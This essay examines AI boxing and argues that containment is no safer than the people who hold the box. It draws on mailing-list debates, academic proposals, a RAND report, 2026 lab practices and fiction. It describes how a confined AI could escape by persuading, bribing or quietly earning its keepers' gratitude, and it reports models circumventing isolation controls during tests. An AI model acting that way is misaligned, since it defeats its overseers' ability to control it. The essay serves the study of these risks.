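# AI boxing and the reliability of the people who hold the box

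## What AI boxing is and whom it relies on

AI boxing, also called AI confinement or containment, means restricting a capable AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its overseers control. The idea developed around superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. If nobody knows what such a system would do when free, boxing would let people study it where it can do little. The wiki of LessWrong, a web forum that has long covered AI risk, describes a system cut off from the world "save for limited communication with its human liaison". The two challenges it lists are stopping the system from interacting with the world and stopping it from convincing someone to let it out.

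Computer security can do a good deal about unwanted interaction but much less about the liaison. People also install the security, suspend it for repairs and choose the system's work. This is the basis for the argument that a box is no safer than its overseers, even with perfect security. The argument sets only an upper limit on safety, since honest and careful staff cannot make up for faulty security.

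### One machine, one terminal, four people

Suppose a laboratory runs a capable model on a single computer in a locked room, with no network connection. Two researchers use the one terminal beside it to type questions and read the model's answers as text. A technician maintains the hardware and has a key to the room. A director decides which problems the model works on, and only the director may approve a change to the set-up.

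The room, the lock and the missing cable make up the box. The terminal is its channel, a path along which information or effects pass between the system and the world. All four people are overseers, since each has authority over the system or access to its restrictions. A gatekeeper is an overseer who can release the system or widen its access. This laboratory has at least two, because the director can authorise a cable and the technician can plug one in. The controlling group is the people who decide what the system is for. Here that is the director alone, though a real director would answer to owners, a board and perhaps a government.

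Release is any decision or act that gives the system materially more access to the world, whether at once or in small steps. The small steps are easy to miss. Suppose a researcher asks the model to repair the laboratory's accounting software, copies the answer onto an office computer and runs it. Code that the model wrote now runs on a networked machine, though nobody has touched a cable. A month later the director, tired of the copying, lets the terminal send files directly to the office. Deciding whether either step was "material" takes judgement, and the same four people make that decision.

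*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) divides the work along similar lines. It describes a container for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. The container enforces rules on whom the system may communicate with and how, but developers have to choose the rules. Several of the technical requirements also assume that someone is paying attention. The container should protect the log files, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees what it really computed, and it should have tripwires that halt the system and notify developers when something looks wrong. Someone still has to read the logs and decide when a halted system may run again.

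### Why a useful box has a channel, and someone who can widen it

A box with no channel would be very safe but pointless, because the laboratory would learn nothing from the machine inside. Both the system's value to its owners and any harm it can do come through the channel.

Designers can limit how much a boxed AI communicates. An oracle AI, a system meant only to answer questions, needs less contact with the world than one that sends messages or runs programs, and its owners can restrict its answers further. Babcock and colleagues discuss limiting output to a small number of multiple-choice questions. An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, compared with thousands for a page of prose, which leaves hardly any room for persuasion. It also leaves hardly any room for explanation, so a researcher who receives "option C" cannot see the reasoning that would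 justify acting on it. Babcock and colleagues accept that the restriction works against persuasion but would severely hamper both the use and the study of the system.

They sort containment measures by the burden each imposes. Light measures are about as burdensome as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably compromise performance or ease of development, and heavy ones severely hinder the system's performance, development or usefulness. They thought that for research in 2016, anything beyond light containment was unnecessary and unlikely to be adopted, but that light containment would probably not be enough for systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves. They add that an untrusted system above some level of intelligence should not hold two-way conversations, and that at a still higher level people should handle even its log files with great care. This is awkward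 because the rules have to tighten as the system becomes more intelligent, which is also when talking to it becomes most valuable.

Somebody must also be able to loosen the rules, because hardware breaks and software needs updating. More importantly, developers test a system to decide whether to use it more widely, so a box that nobody could ever open would defeat the purpose of most testing. Such a box also wouldn't remove the controlling group's discretion, since a director who still had the plans could build a second machine and leave it unlocked.

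Containing AI systems can delay a company's work, which gives the people who can lift restrictions a continuing reason to do so. In August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tightened network restrictions and isolation across its research systems, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

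### Vinge's prisoner

An influential early objection to boxing concerned the people outside the box. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented it in March 1993, at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. It also discussed a proposal by Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, that people could constrain such minds with rules or physical confinement, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

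The reply rests on a thought experiment in which you are confined to your house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that "would incidentally set you free". At that ratio, if a master spends one minute reading a message, you have nearly two years to compose the next. Vinge guessed that a mind this fast would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would still be more than fifty thousand years for that mind.

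The important word is "incidentally". Vinge's masters never decide to free anyone. They follow advice because it looks useful, and the prisoner's freedom comes along as a side effect, much as the accounting code came out of the locked room. A gatekeeper who has sworn never to open the door is no protection if colleagues act on what they read. (The wording matters here. In a revised text, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote only of "a way to escape", which would do equally well for a prisoner who picks the lock.)

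Vinge's thought experiment is weak evidence. It assumes that the captive wants to leave and knows its keepers well enough to write advice they will follow, and Vinge expresses "little doubt" about the outcome without demonstrating it. Speed may also matter less than the story implies. A few lines later, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. A fast mind on a slow data link could similarly receive too little information to learn much about its keepers. The thought experiment makes release through advice conceivable but doesn't show how likely it is.

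Vinge also argued against relying on rules built into the mind itself. Rules strict enough to be safe would produce a device plainly inferior to an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. The same reasoning applies to confinement. If it makes a system less useful, rivals who confine theirs less will gain an advantage, and overseers will feel pressure to loosen the confinement even if the system never tries to influence them. Later writers, including Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, worked on how people might use an oracle AI despite such difficulties.

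### Three failures, and two questions of trust

Overseers can let a box down in three ways. They may give in to persuasion, they may be careless, or they may serve themselves.

Persuasion requires a system whose output pushes towards release and a person who reads or hears it. After months of excellent answers, one of the researchers may trust the model more than the director does and find its case for a database connection hard to fault. Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for getting past a safeguard by influencing the people who run it. The target can be someone other than the person in charge, such as the technician, who has a key.

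Carelessness can breach the box even if the AI inside is not clever. The technician might connect the computer to the office network on a Friday evening to fetch an update, then forget to unplug it before going home. Babcock and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of physically isolated machines, noting that developers may create unintended connections to work around technical problems.

Other overseers knowingly exploit the model for their own gain. A laboratory's director might have it choose investments for a private account or plan a campaign against a rival on the board. A researcher might copy the model and sell it. Such people are insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who misuse it or let others misuse it. They may not feel that they are doing wrong, and a director may sincerely believe that whatever benefits the laboratory benefits everyone.

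Which failure is most likely matters, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Suppose the laboratory cuts terminal access from two researchers to the director alone. The model now has fewer people to persuade, but the director has no colleagues to notice any private errands. An automatic lock would help with the forgetful technician but would not stop a director who holds the override. Multi-party approval, which requires two or more authorised people to consent to an action, looks better against all three failures, provided that those people do not share the same blind spot or interest.

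Boxing raises two questions about whether the overseers can be trusted. One is whether they will keep the system contained, and the other is what they will do with it while they have it. Most discussion of boxing concerns the first. But when the director uses the system to play the markets, the box is working perfectly, since nothing has escaped and every answer has passed through the approved channel to an authorised person. Stronger containment would not help, and it might make things worse by ensuring that nobody else can use the system. Making the system obedient would not be enough either, because it matters whom the system obeys. The director might even have helped train it and given it a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

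A researcher who sells the model fails both tests, but most failures involve only one. A group can contain an AI carefully and still use it to gain power over everyone else, or it can have good aims and leave the AI's network cable plugged in.

### What counts as a box in late 2026

No leading AI company keeps its most capable models the way the imaginary laboratory does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development and use into three stages: research inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments), internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 published a detailed summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

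The research stage comes closest to a classic box. OpenAI now trains its frontier models, the most capable ones, without internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company's reason is that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment here means training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. A central control system stops a model's output within 35 seconds after someone orders a halt, and also does so if the control system itself becomes unavailable.

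In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted a different channel by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Companies added these restrictions after problems arose. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models had circumvented the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests that summer.

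Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model it has not released to the public, is a box only in a loose sense. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model at this stage of OpenAI's process can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk, and relies more on alignment, automated safeguards and monitoring than on isolation. The company restricts who may use the model, which does little to isolate the model from the outside world and gives the controlling group exclusive use of it. Internal deployment therefore most plainly raises the question of what overseers do with a system they hold.

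Many people act as gatekeepers at this stage, mostly in routine ways. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, an internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. Ordinary users also make small decisions about access all day. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that pauses a long-running session when the model seems to be bypassing a restriction. The monitor alerts the user, who then acts as a gatekeeper, perhaps with a deadline, and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

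Companies offer other models to the public, and individuals and organisations connect them to the web, their files and other software. The companies still monitor these models and block some requests, but the models are not boxed. A company may keep a newer model behind several layers of isolation while the public uses its predecessor.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

Nobody has yet held a superintelligence in a box, so all the evidence about its keepers is indirect. Theoretical argument can show that a weakness follows from certain assumptions, as with Vinge's prisoner, but not whether those assumptions hold. Fiction can make a way of failing vivid and reveal what an audience will find believable, but it cannot show how often keepers fail. In role-played tests such as the AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper. If the AI player gets out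 even once, that disproves the claim that no gatekeeper would ever give in, but a handful of games between volunteers cannot establish how often gatekeepers would.

Controlled experiments measure how far a conversation with a machine shifts people's beliefs or conduct compared with people who had no such conversation, usually with much less at stake than the release of a dangerous system. The record of other guarded institutions is more relevant to carelessness and insiders, because it shows how people who were chosen carefully behave over years of dull routine. This record is a weaker guide to AI boxing because most of what these people guard cannot talk to them.

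The conduct of AI companies is closest to the real case because it involves real models, human overseers and commercial pressure, although much of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies themselves. The record of boards, laws and regulators can show whether anyone is able to stop a controlling group that wants to carry on. Experiments on persuasion cannot show this, because a director who misuses a confined system may never have needed persuading.

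## What containment proposals assume about their operators

### The ceiling argument

The claim that a box is no safer than its overseers follows from a few lines of probability. Take some period, say a year, during which a system ought to stay confined. Containment holds for that year only if no authorised person releases the system and the system also fails to break out through a flaw in its hardware or software. So:

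P(containment holds) = P(no authorised release) × P(walls hold, given no authorised release)

The last term is a probability and can't exceed 1, which leaves:

P(containment holds) ≤ P(no authorised release)

Better walls bring a laboratory closer to the upper limit on the right-hand side, but never above it. The limit holds even if people and walls don't fail independently, because the last term already accounts for any connection between them.

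Suppose, for illustration, that the overseers have a 5% chance of wrongly releasing the system during the year, and the walls have a 1% chance of failing. Containment then holds with a probability of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. Perfect walls would raise that to 95%. Halving the chance of a wrongful release instead would raise it to about 96.5%.

This argument is nearly a truism, and it applies to bank vaults as much as to AI. It proves that the overseers' reliability limits the box's reliability, but not that the limit is low. If overseers would slip only once in a million years, the walls would be the main concern, since the same algebra shows that they set a limit too. Concluding that boxing is hopeless also requires evidence about how reliable people are.

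Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing against boxing for several years when a correspondent suggested that an AI able to argue its way past a jailer would never be in the bottle in the first place. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) mostly agreed, but expected people to go on proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory. Yudkowsky wrote that all of this would be "moot" if one could clearly demonstrate that humans cannot keep the AI in. The argument depends on that demonstration, which Yudkowsky tried to supply with the AI-box experiment.

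The length of confinement also matters, and how much depends on why gatekeepers fail. If there is a 1% chance each month that someone gives way, the chance that the box stays closed for five years is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. If instead one gatekeeper in a hundred would open the box in the first month and the other ninety-nine never would, the chance is 99% after a month and still 99% after five years. A laboratory that looked only at its first month couldn't tell which case it was in. Fatigue, staff turnover and growing trust in the machine all make the first case more likely, though nobody has yet confined a superintelligence to test this.

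The word "ought" also creates a difficulty. A release that follows honest and successful testing is not a breach of confinement, so only premature releases should count against the overseers. But the overseers themselves judge whether the testing has succeeded, and a person who approves a release by mistake will normally believe it is justified.

### What if nobody can open the box?

The obvious way to avoid this ceiling is to give nobody the power to release the system. P(no authorised release) is then 1, and containment depends only on how well the box itself prevents escape.

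In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a protocol for more secure confinement, which might delay the harm from superintelligence while letting humanity benefit from it. Under the protocol, people would supervise, maintain and question the AI only through unintelligent programs that have no option to release it.

However, someone has to install those programs, and someone can replace them. Removing the release option from a menu moves the power to release the AI from the people who use the menu to the people who can edit it. This may well be worth doing, because rewriting software takes longer than pressing a button and leaves more traces, and the delay gives a gatekeeper time to reconsider. Containment can then be more reliable, but the reliability of the people who can change the software still limits it.

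*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) lists some very strict measures that still depend on people. One is to put the data centre somewhere extremely inaccessible. This makes release slow and conspicuous, but someone can still travel there and let the AI out. Another is to run the AI as a homomorphically encrypted computation. The computer works on scrambled data throughout, and only someone with the key can read the results, so the key holder becomes the gatekeeper.

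A laboratory could go further and build a machine that runs for a week, prints its results and erases itself, with no way to interrupt or extend the run. The ceiling would be very near 1 for that week, but what happens afterwards would depend on the person who reads the printout.

Stronger containment can even reduce security by making its operators less reliable. Babcock and colleagues worry about a container that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something security-critical to get around a limitation. They also expect that developers may ignore or disable tripwires that seem to raise false alarms, "to disastrous effect". Each added restriction gives staff another reason to bypass the safeguards, so designers can't treat the strength of the container and the reliability of its operators as independent.

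### A corporation's captive, 1998

People were arguing about this well before there was much academic literature on it. In December 1998, Brian Atkins asked an internet mailing list whether a superintelligent AI would really break out no matter what its keepers did, an idea Atkins found "a little far-fetched".

In *RE: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, Billy Brown (1998) gave six reasons for thinking containment infeasible. Three were about software: every operating system he could think of had had serious security problems, a superintelligence would need far more complex programs, and it would write better code than the people trying to contain it.

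The rest would apply even to a perfectly secure sandbox. Somebody has to talk to the AI to find out what it is like, and it could persuade that person, bribe them, or give away valuable programs containing "seeds of itself". It could go to court and argue that it was a person and that its owners were keeping it as a slave, which Brown thought would be easy to argue because it would be true. Or it could appeal to the public through reporters. Brown had thought of all six in fifteen minutes and wondered what a mind with an IQ of a thousand would come up with.

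The length of this list alone is poor evidence, because items are easy to add and each still needs a particular person to give in. But Brown's last two items involve people a laboratory doesn't choose. A judge who orders a release, or a minister who yields to a newspaper campaign, has authority over the box without having passed a security screening.

Yudkowsky's reply to Atkins discussed some of the same problems. Even software designed for security has flaws, and a sufficiently intelligent system might exploit the physics of its hardware. People are open to manipulation, and the AI needs only one of them to make a small opening, which it can then widen by other means. Yudkowsky added that running a mind inside enough protective software might slow it a thousandfold, in which case less scrupulous groups would probably have an AI ten years earlier. Yudkowsky allowed that there was perhaps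 a 5% chance of everything going right, but did not calculate that figure.

Atkins (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, made the proposal more concrete by imagining a large corporation that builds a "slave" superintelligence to take down its rivals more easily. The machine sits in a physically secure room, cut off from the internet and all other computers, and very strict procedures govern the staff who deal with it. Atkins asked whether this shouldn't be enough to contain it, barring a silly plot device or some wild discovery in physics.

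Brown replied by asking what the corporation would have its captive do. It might write programs that no human could understand, to run on computers outside the vault, design machines for people to build, or tell them how to solve their political and economic problems. Brown thought anything of that kind from a superintelligence would be a trap that could free it, destroy its keepers, or both. The same problem arises with the "incidental" escape of Vinge's prisoner and with the self-erasing machine's printout.

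Brown conceded that the company might get something useful from a "merely Transhuman" AI, one that is cleverer than people but not overwhelmingly so. Brown gave this concession too little weight. If an AI is clever enough to crush a firm's competitors but not clever enough to escape, Atkins's vault works as designed, which is good for the corporation and bad for everybody else. Brown's answer to the scenario never addressed the corporation's purpose. Yudkowsky had been answering Atkins's earlier, more general question, in which the owners had no stated purpose. All three correspondents argued about whether the AI would escape and took what its owners were doing with it as given.

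### Visitors without a key, 2001

The question came up again in June 2001 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. Jimmy Wales, who had co-founded Wikipedia that January, imagined a cleverer box for a superintelligence whose designers had done their best to make it friendly but couldn't be sure they had succeeded. In his scenario, Wales goes into the box armed but without a key and talks to the AI for thirty minutes. The person who hears the AI's arguments therefore can't open the door.

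Carl Feynman, another member of the list, replied that keeping an AI in a box is easy if you never intend to let it out. But a useful jail has to be able to release its prisoner, and somebody must decide when. He then told a story about how that decision might go.

Visitors see the AI one at a time, and it gives each of them something valuable. The first gets stock tips and becomes a billionaire, and the second gets advice that saves a marriage. Later visitors come out with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the spiritual insights to start a peaceful mass movement, and the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI is always very nice and never asks to be freed.

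In Feynman's story, a series of visitors come to see the person who holds the key. A billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI can run a mutual fund. A mathematician wants to correspond with it, a guru's followers plan a vigil on the lawn, and a pharmacologist wants it to have a brain scanner, a chemistry laboratory and some patients. If the key-holder refuses them all, he or she must still deal with the board of directors, the government, and the system administrator, who has taken a backup tape. Feynman thought that a superintelligence might well be able to control people's minds, but deliberately left this out because some people doubted it and the story didn't need it.

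Wales's design keeps the key out of reach of the conversation with the AI, but it can't protect the key-holder from people who have talked to the AI and benefited. In terms of the ceiling, P(no authorised release) depends on everyone who can overrule, replace, pay or rob the key-holders, as well as on the key-holders themselves. Each visitor in the story wants a modest extension of the AI's access, for a purpose that sounds good and may well be good, and none of them asks for it to go free.

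The AI's record is evidence that it is safe only if an unsafe AI would have been less likely to produce the same record. If a hostile AI that wanted to get out would have been just as likely to hand over the same five presents, then by Bayes' rule the presents should not change an observer's odds that the AI is safe. The presents do show that the AI is useful, and a grateful person can easily mistake usefulness for safety.

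The story has some weaknesses. It requires a laboratory that the public knows about, since a crowd wouldn't otherwise gather outside for a vigil. A secret laboratory would avoid the crowd, but fewer outsiders could watch its owners. The key-holder could also meet much of the demand without opening the box, by letting the mathematician come back later with more questions. The pressure becomes hard to resist when the box itself keeps people from the benefit, as it does for the pharmacologist's patients.

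Feynman concluded that no jail can hold a superintelligence for long if people outside really want to talk to it, so its makers should build it to be friendly rather than rely on locking it up. The story can't establish a conclusion that strong, but it does show how ordinary gratitude and ambition could lead to a release even when everyone involved acts in good faith.

### Who "we" are in the academic proposals

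In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed what he called the "leakproof singularity", in which people develop advanced AI inside a virtual world that lets nothing out. He concluded that a truly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because a virtual world needs a channel to the outside to be useful, and its creators could presumably widen that channel.

A system smarter than any human could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save if its keepers let it act. A far smarter one could work out from human psychology which messages would get it out. It might not even need a conversation if it had human texts to learn from and knew people were watching. Chalmers therefore wanted to minimize the information leaking in as well as out, and thought boxing had reasonable prospects only with earlier, weaker systems.

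In Chalmers's confinement proposal, "we" watch the systems, decide whether they will be helpful to us, and then lower the barriers in stages. The pronoun is natural in an essay about humanity's prospects, but in practice a particular company or ministry would do the watching and deciding, and its leaders would understand "helpful to us" differently from their rivals. Chalmers gives careful attention to what a confined AI could do to its keepers but very little to what they might want from it.

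Chalmers raises a possibility that the mailing lists had only touched on. If the systems in the virtual world are conscious, switching that world off would be a form of genocide, so he suggests slowing it down instead. An overseer who took this seriously might go further and release the systems for their own sake. The systems would not need to trick or bribe the overseer, who might be unusually conscientious.

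Yampolskiy's protocol, written in answer to Chalmers, is meant to make persuasion impossible by restricting what people ask. It allows only "safe questions", meaning ones that a human could eventually answer without the AI. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising candidate cures for cancer, one of which works, and each would take three years to develop and test. A scientist who picks at random finds the cure after three years half the time and after six years the other half, or four and a half years on average. An honest AI that names the right one saves a year and a half on average. A dishonest AI can do no worse than make the scientist try the wrong one first, which might have happened anyway. The answer is a single bit, and a group of experts can check beforehand that the question is safe.

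This is a neat design, and Babcock and colleagues regard Yampolskiy's work on limiting communication as encouraging progress on the human side of containment. But it depends on people being content with safe questions. Someone whose relative has cancer will want to ask the AI for a cure, and will not be satisfied if it may only choose between two existing candidates. No protocol would restrain the experts, who would face that demand every day. The definition also guards against the AI but not against the person asking, so it would allow a question like "Which of these two plans for bankrupting our competitor should we try first?"

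*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) is more pessimistic than Yampolskiy's earlier work. It describes boxing and other methods that limit what a system can do as at best temporary safety measures. The paper defines the control problem by asking how *humanity* can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, which again treats the box as having a single owner. But Yampolskiy also observes that worst-case thinking about AI has traditionally covered flawed systems and left out those whose designers intended them to be malevolent. The paper mentions "malevolent orders" as one reason not to build a machine that simply does what people tell it.

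Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took the least flattering view of the operators. In a 2012 paper on oracle AI, they described humans as prone to error, hungry for power and vulnerable to social manipulation, and they left the design of institutions to cope with such people outside the paper's scope. That limit is reasonable for a paper about oracles, but it means that even they assume a working institution around the box.

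Engineers have mostly written about better operators. In the introduction to their 2016 paper on containment, Babcock and colleagues considered what "prudent early AGI research teams" would do before using their creations. Their 2017 guidelines go into more detail about how such teams might fail. High stakes cause stress, which leads to mistakes. An employee might deliberately release the system for ideological reasons, and a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies. The act that lets an AI out could look harmless, particularly to a non-expert who receives a message and doesn't see why plugging something in would matter.

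However, Babcock and colleagues see one advantage over ordinary corporate security, where anyone in the company may click on the wrong link. Only a handful of people need to deal directly with a confined AI, so their employer can screen and train them carefully. But those people could face "extremely clever trickery", and in 2017 nobody had explored countermeasures.

Screening helps most with things screeners know to look for, such as debts, grudges or links to a foreign government. Predicting how someone will respond to a persuader nobody has yet met is much harder. The director has the technician vetted, but the guidelines don't provide for the reverse. The guidelines' threat model, which sets out what an attacker might want and be able to do, has separate headings for the AI's motivation and capabilities. The guidelines discuss the overseers six sections later, under "human factors".

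The table compares who holds the box in each discussion, and which of the holders' failings its authors had in view.

| Discussion | Who holds the box | Failures considered | Failures assumed away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkins, Brown and Yudkowsky, 1998 | In Atkins's example, a corporation out to beat its rivals | Persuasion, bribes, lawsuits, press campaigns, insecure software | Harm from the corporation's own plans |
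| Wales and Feynman, 2001 | A key-holder who answers to a board and a government | Pressure from people who have benefited, theft of a copy | A key-holder who keeps the AI in and exploits it |
| Chalmers, 2010 | "We" | Persuasion, with or without a conversation | Conflicts among the people whom "we" covers |
| Yampolskiy, 2011 | Researchers, with experts to vet their questions | Persuasion through the AI's answers | Experts who relax the rules or approve harmful questions |
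| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | The users of an oracle AI | Error, hunger for power, manipulation | Failure of the institutions around them |
| Babcock and colleagues, 2017 | A small research staff, screened and trained | Stress, trickery, ideological release, espionage, disabled tripwires | Leaders who misuse an AI that stays contained |

### The case that people can hold out

Much of this literature moves quickly from the premise that a superintelligence would be very persuasive to the conclusion that it would persuade its keepers. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater don't accept that step. The summary of their 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, puts forward the hypothesis that reliable safeguards are feasible. They aim to make an attack slow, resource-intensive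 and likely to attract notice, and don't promise a perfect defence.

The hypothesis rests on limits in computation, information theory and the manipulation of physical objects that apply to any mind, however intelligent. To illustrate these limits, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine Alice and Bob exchanging a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt codes that resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a truly random key as long as the message and used only once.

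The one-time pad is an example of such a limit. For any message of the right length, exactly one key would turn the text AIvan has intercepted into that message, and all keys are equally likely. "Attack at dawn" and "Cancel the cake" (given suitable padding) fit the evidence equally well, so AIvan can learn nothing from the intercepted text about which message Alice sent, apart from its maximum length. More intelligence doesn't help, because the text contains no further information about the message. But Alice and Bob both have copies of the pad, and the secret is safe only if neither of them gives it away. Their reliability therefore limits the security of even a cipher that no superintelligence could break.

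Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", routes that bypass a security protocol. But they note that persuasion "is not assured", so an AI that relies on it could fail, and each attempt risks detection. They add that defenders can make persuasion less likely to succeed by requiring multi-party approval, or by splitting a secret so that no one person holds enough of it to be worth persuading.

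Suppose a confined AI keeps trying to persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. With probability *d*, the gatekeeper instead reports the attempt and the laboratory shuts the system down. Otherwise the AI tries again. If it never gives up, its overall chance of getting out is *s*/(*s* + *d*). When *s* is 1% and *d* is 20%, that chance is just under 5%. If the gatekeeper reports only one attempt in two hundred, it rises to two in three. The chance of escape depends on how often people report attempts compared with how often they give in, so even a weak persuader will probably succeed in a laboratory where nobody reports anything.

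Feynman's AI would defeat this defence because it never makes an attempt that anybody could report. It answers visitors' questions well, and *d* is close to zero. An AI that understood the risk of detection would have good reason to behave this way, so a threat of shutdown might lead it to wait patiently instead of pleading or offering bribes. Detection protects a laboratory much less against an AI that makes people want to give it more to do than against one that asks to leave.

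Critics have other objections to the RAND report's optimism. Several safeguards it favours have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, crossed an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. Manipulating the right person would defeat radio shielding or encryption. The critics like the idea of making an AI persuade several people in turn, but aren't sure this would reduce its chance of success to almost nothing, as the report suggests. They also point out that defenders would have to keep reassessing their security as AI improved, which could take years, and a rapid advance in AI might not leave them enough time.

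These objections weaken the hypothesis without refuting it. Stuxnet shows that one air gap failed, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose several layers because any one of them may fail. They offer a hypothesis for others to formalise and test, without measurements of how people behave under this kind of pressure. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* still leaves open what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system, and says that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives.

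The critics also noted in the RAND report's favour that it is largely about protecting the things an AI might attack, such as critical infrastructure, and that the people who run those things don't work for the AI's owner. The owner controls a conventional box. The report's defences could therefore also work against a company or government that had contained its AI and was using it to seize power, a danger that the containment papers mostly leave out. They would also be an enormous undertaking, since the defenders would have to secure weapons, power stations, water supplies and much else, and each site has its own gatekeepers.

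## Stories of captives and keepers, and what they can show

Stories cover more of the ways keepers fail than the writing on containment does, which has mostly asked how a captive might get out. Fictional keepers give in to a plea, switch off the fences to steal something, or, in one story, hold the captive securely and use it to take over the world. People who argue about AI borrow these plots freely, and Carl Feynman's scenario of the grateful visitors was really a short story. The borrowing can mislead, because people sometimes cite a story for a danger it hardly contains.

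### Keepers who open the door

In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman hauls up a sealed jar and opens it. The jinni inside has vowed to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman says he can't believe that anyone so large ever fitted into so small a jar, and when the jinni climbs back in to prove it, the fisherman shuts him inside. The jinni pleads and promises to make him rich. The fisherman refuses at first, then makes the jinni swear an oath, opens the jar again and profits from it.

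Only the second release resembles a gatekeeper's decision, because the first time the fisherman does not know what is in the jar. The second release ends happily, so the tale is an awkward warning against persuasion. But it ends happily because the jinni keeps his oath, and the fisherman has also just outwitted him with a very simple trick. A gatekeeper could not count on a superintelligence to keep its word or to be so easily outwitted.

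Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) is a closer match for the AI box. Nathan, the head of a technology company, keeps a humanoid robot called Ava behind glass in his remote house. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to judge whether Ava has a mind. Caleb falls for Ava, comes to see Nathan as a jailer, and plans to reprogram the locks to open during a power cut. Nathan discovers the plan and explains that the real test was whether Ava could get Caleb to help her. He thinks he has stopped them, but Caleb had already reprogrammed the locks the day before. Ava escapes, leaving Nathan dead and Caleb trapped in the house.

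Caleb has no authority to free Ava, but he has a chance to reach the controls, like the technician with a key in the imaginary laboratory. He is an odd case to use as evidence about gatekeepers, though, because Nathan chose him partly for being lonely and having no family, and a laboratory that screened its staff would try to avoid such people. Nobody else is watching, either. Caleb also has respectable reasons for what he does, because Nathan has built and discarded earlier robots, at least one of which was desperate to leave. The film has two bad keepers, one who gives way and one who abuses his captives, and a viewer can leave it unsure whether Ava should have stayed inside.

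Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) is an animated version of a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which humanity is the captive. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern. Over many years, people work out that their universe is probably a simulation and that its operators, who are not very bright, are trying to teach them to talk. The humans pretend to be stupid, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, and take over. This takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion human years, a speed advantage of about sixty billion to one, compared with a million to one for Vinge's prisoner.

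The story illustrates the advantages a superintelligence could have even when it receives very little information. It is effective mainly because of its change of viewpoint, since people can imagine outwitting someone slow much more easily than being outwitted themselves. The keepers never suspect anything, though they are neither corrupt nor especially lazy.

However, Yudkowsky chose the speed advantage, and humanity keeps its secret for hundreds of millions of years without one person warning the aliens. The story also does not show the conversations that led to the decisive release. The reader learns that people carefully persuaded the aliens to grant internet access, but not what they said or why it worked. People who doubt that boxing would fail dispute precisely whether such persuasion would work.

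### The thief in *Jurassic Park*

In *Jurassic Park*, Michael Crichton's 1990 novel, which Steven Spielberg filmed in 1993, the dinosaurs escape without anyone being persuaded to free them. Dennis Nedry, who programmed the park's control systems, takes a bribe from a rival company to steal dinosaur embryos. To reach them unnoticed, he switches off the security systems, which also cuts the power to electric fences. He expects to be back within minutes, but he gets lost in a storm and a dinosaur kills him.

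Nedry is an insider who releases the animals as a by-product of a theft, not because he wants them out. He can do this because the park's owner has let one resentful programmer control nearly everything. A rule that two people must approve any shutdown of the fences might have stopped him.

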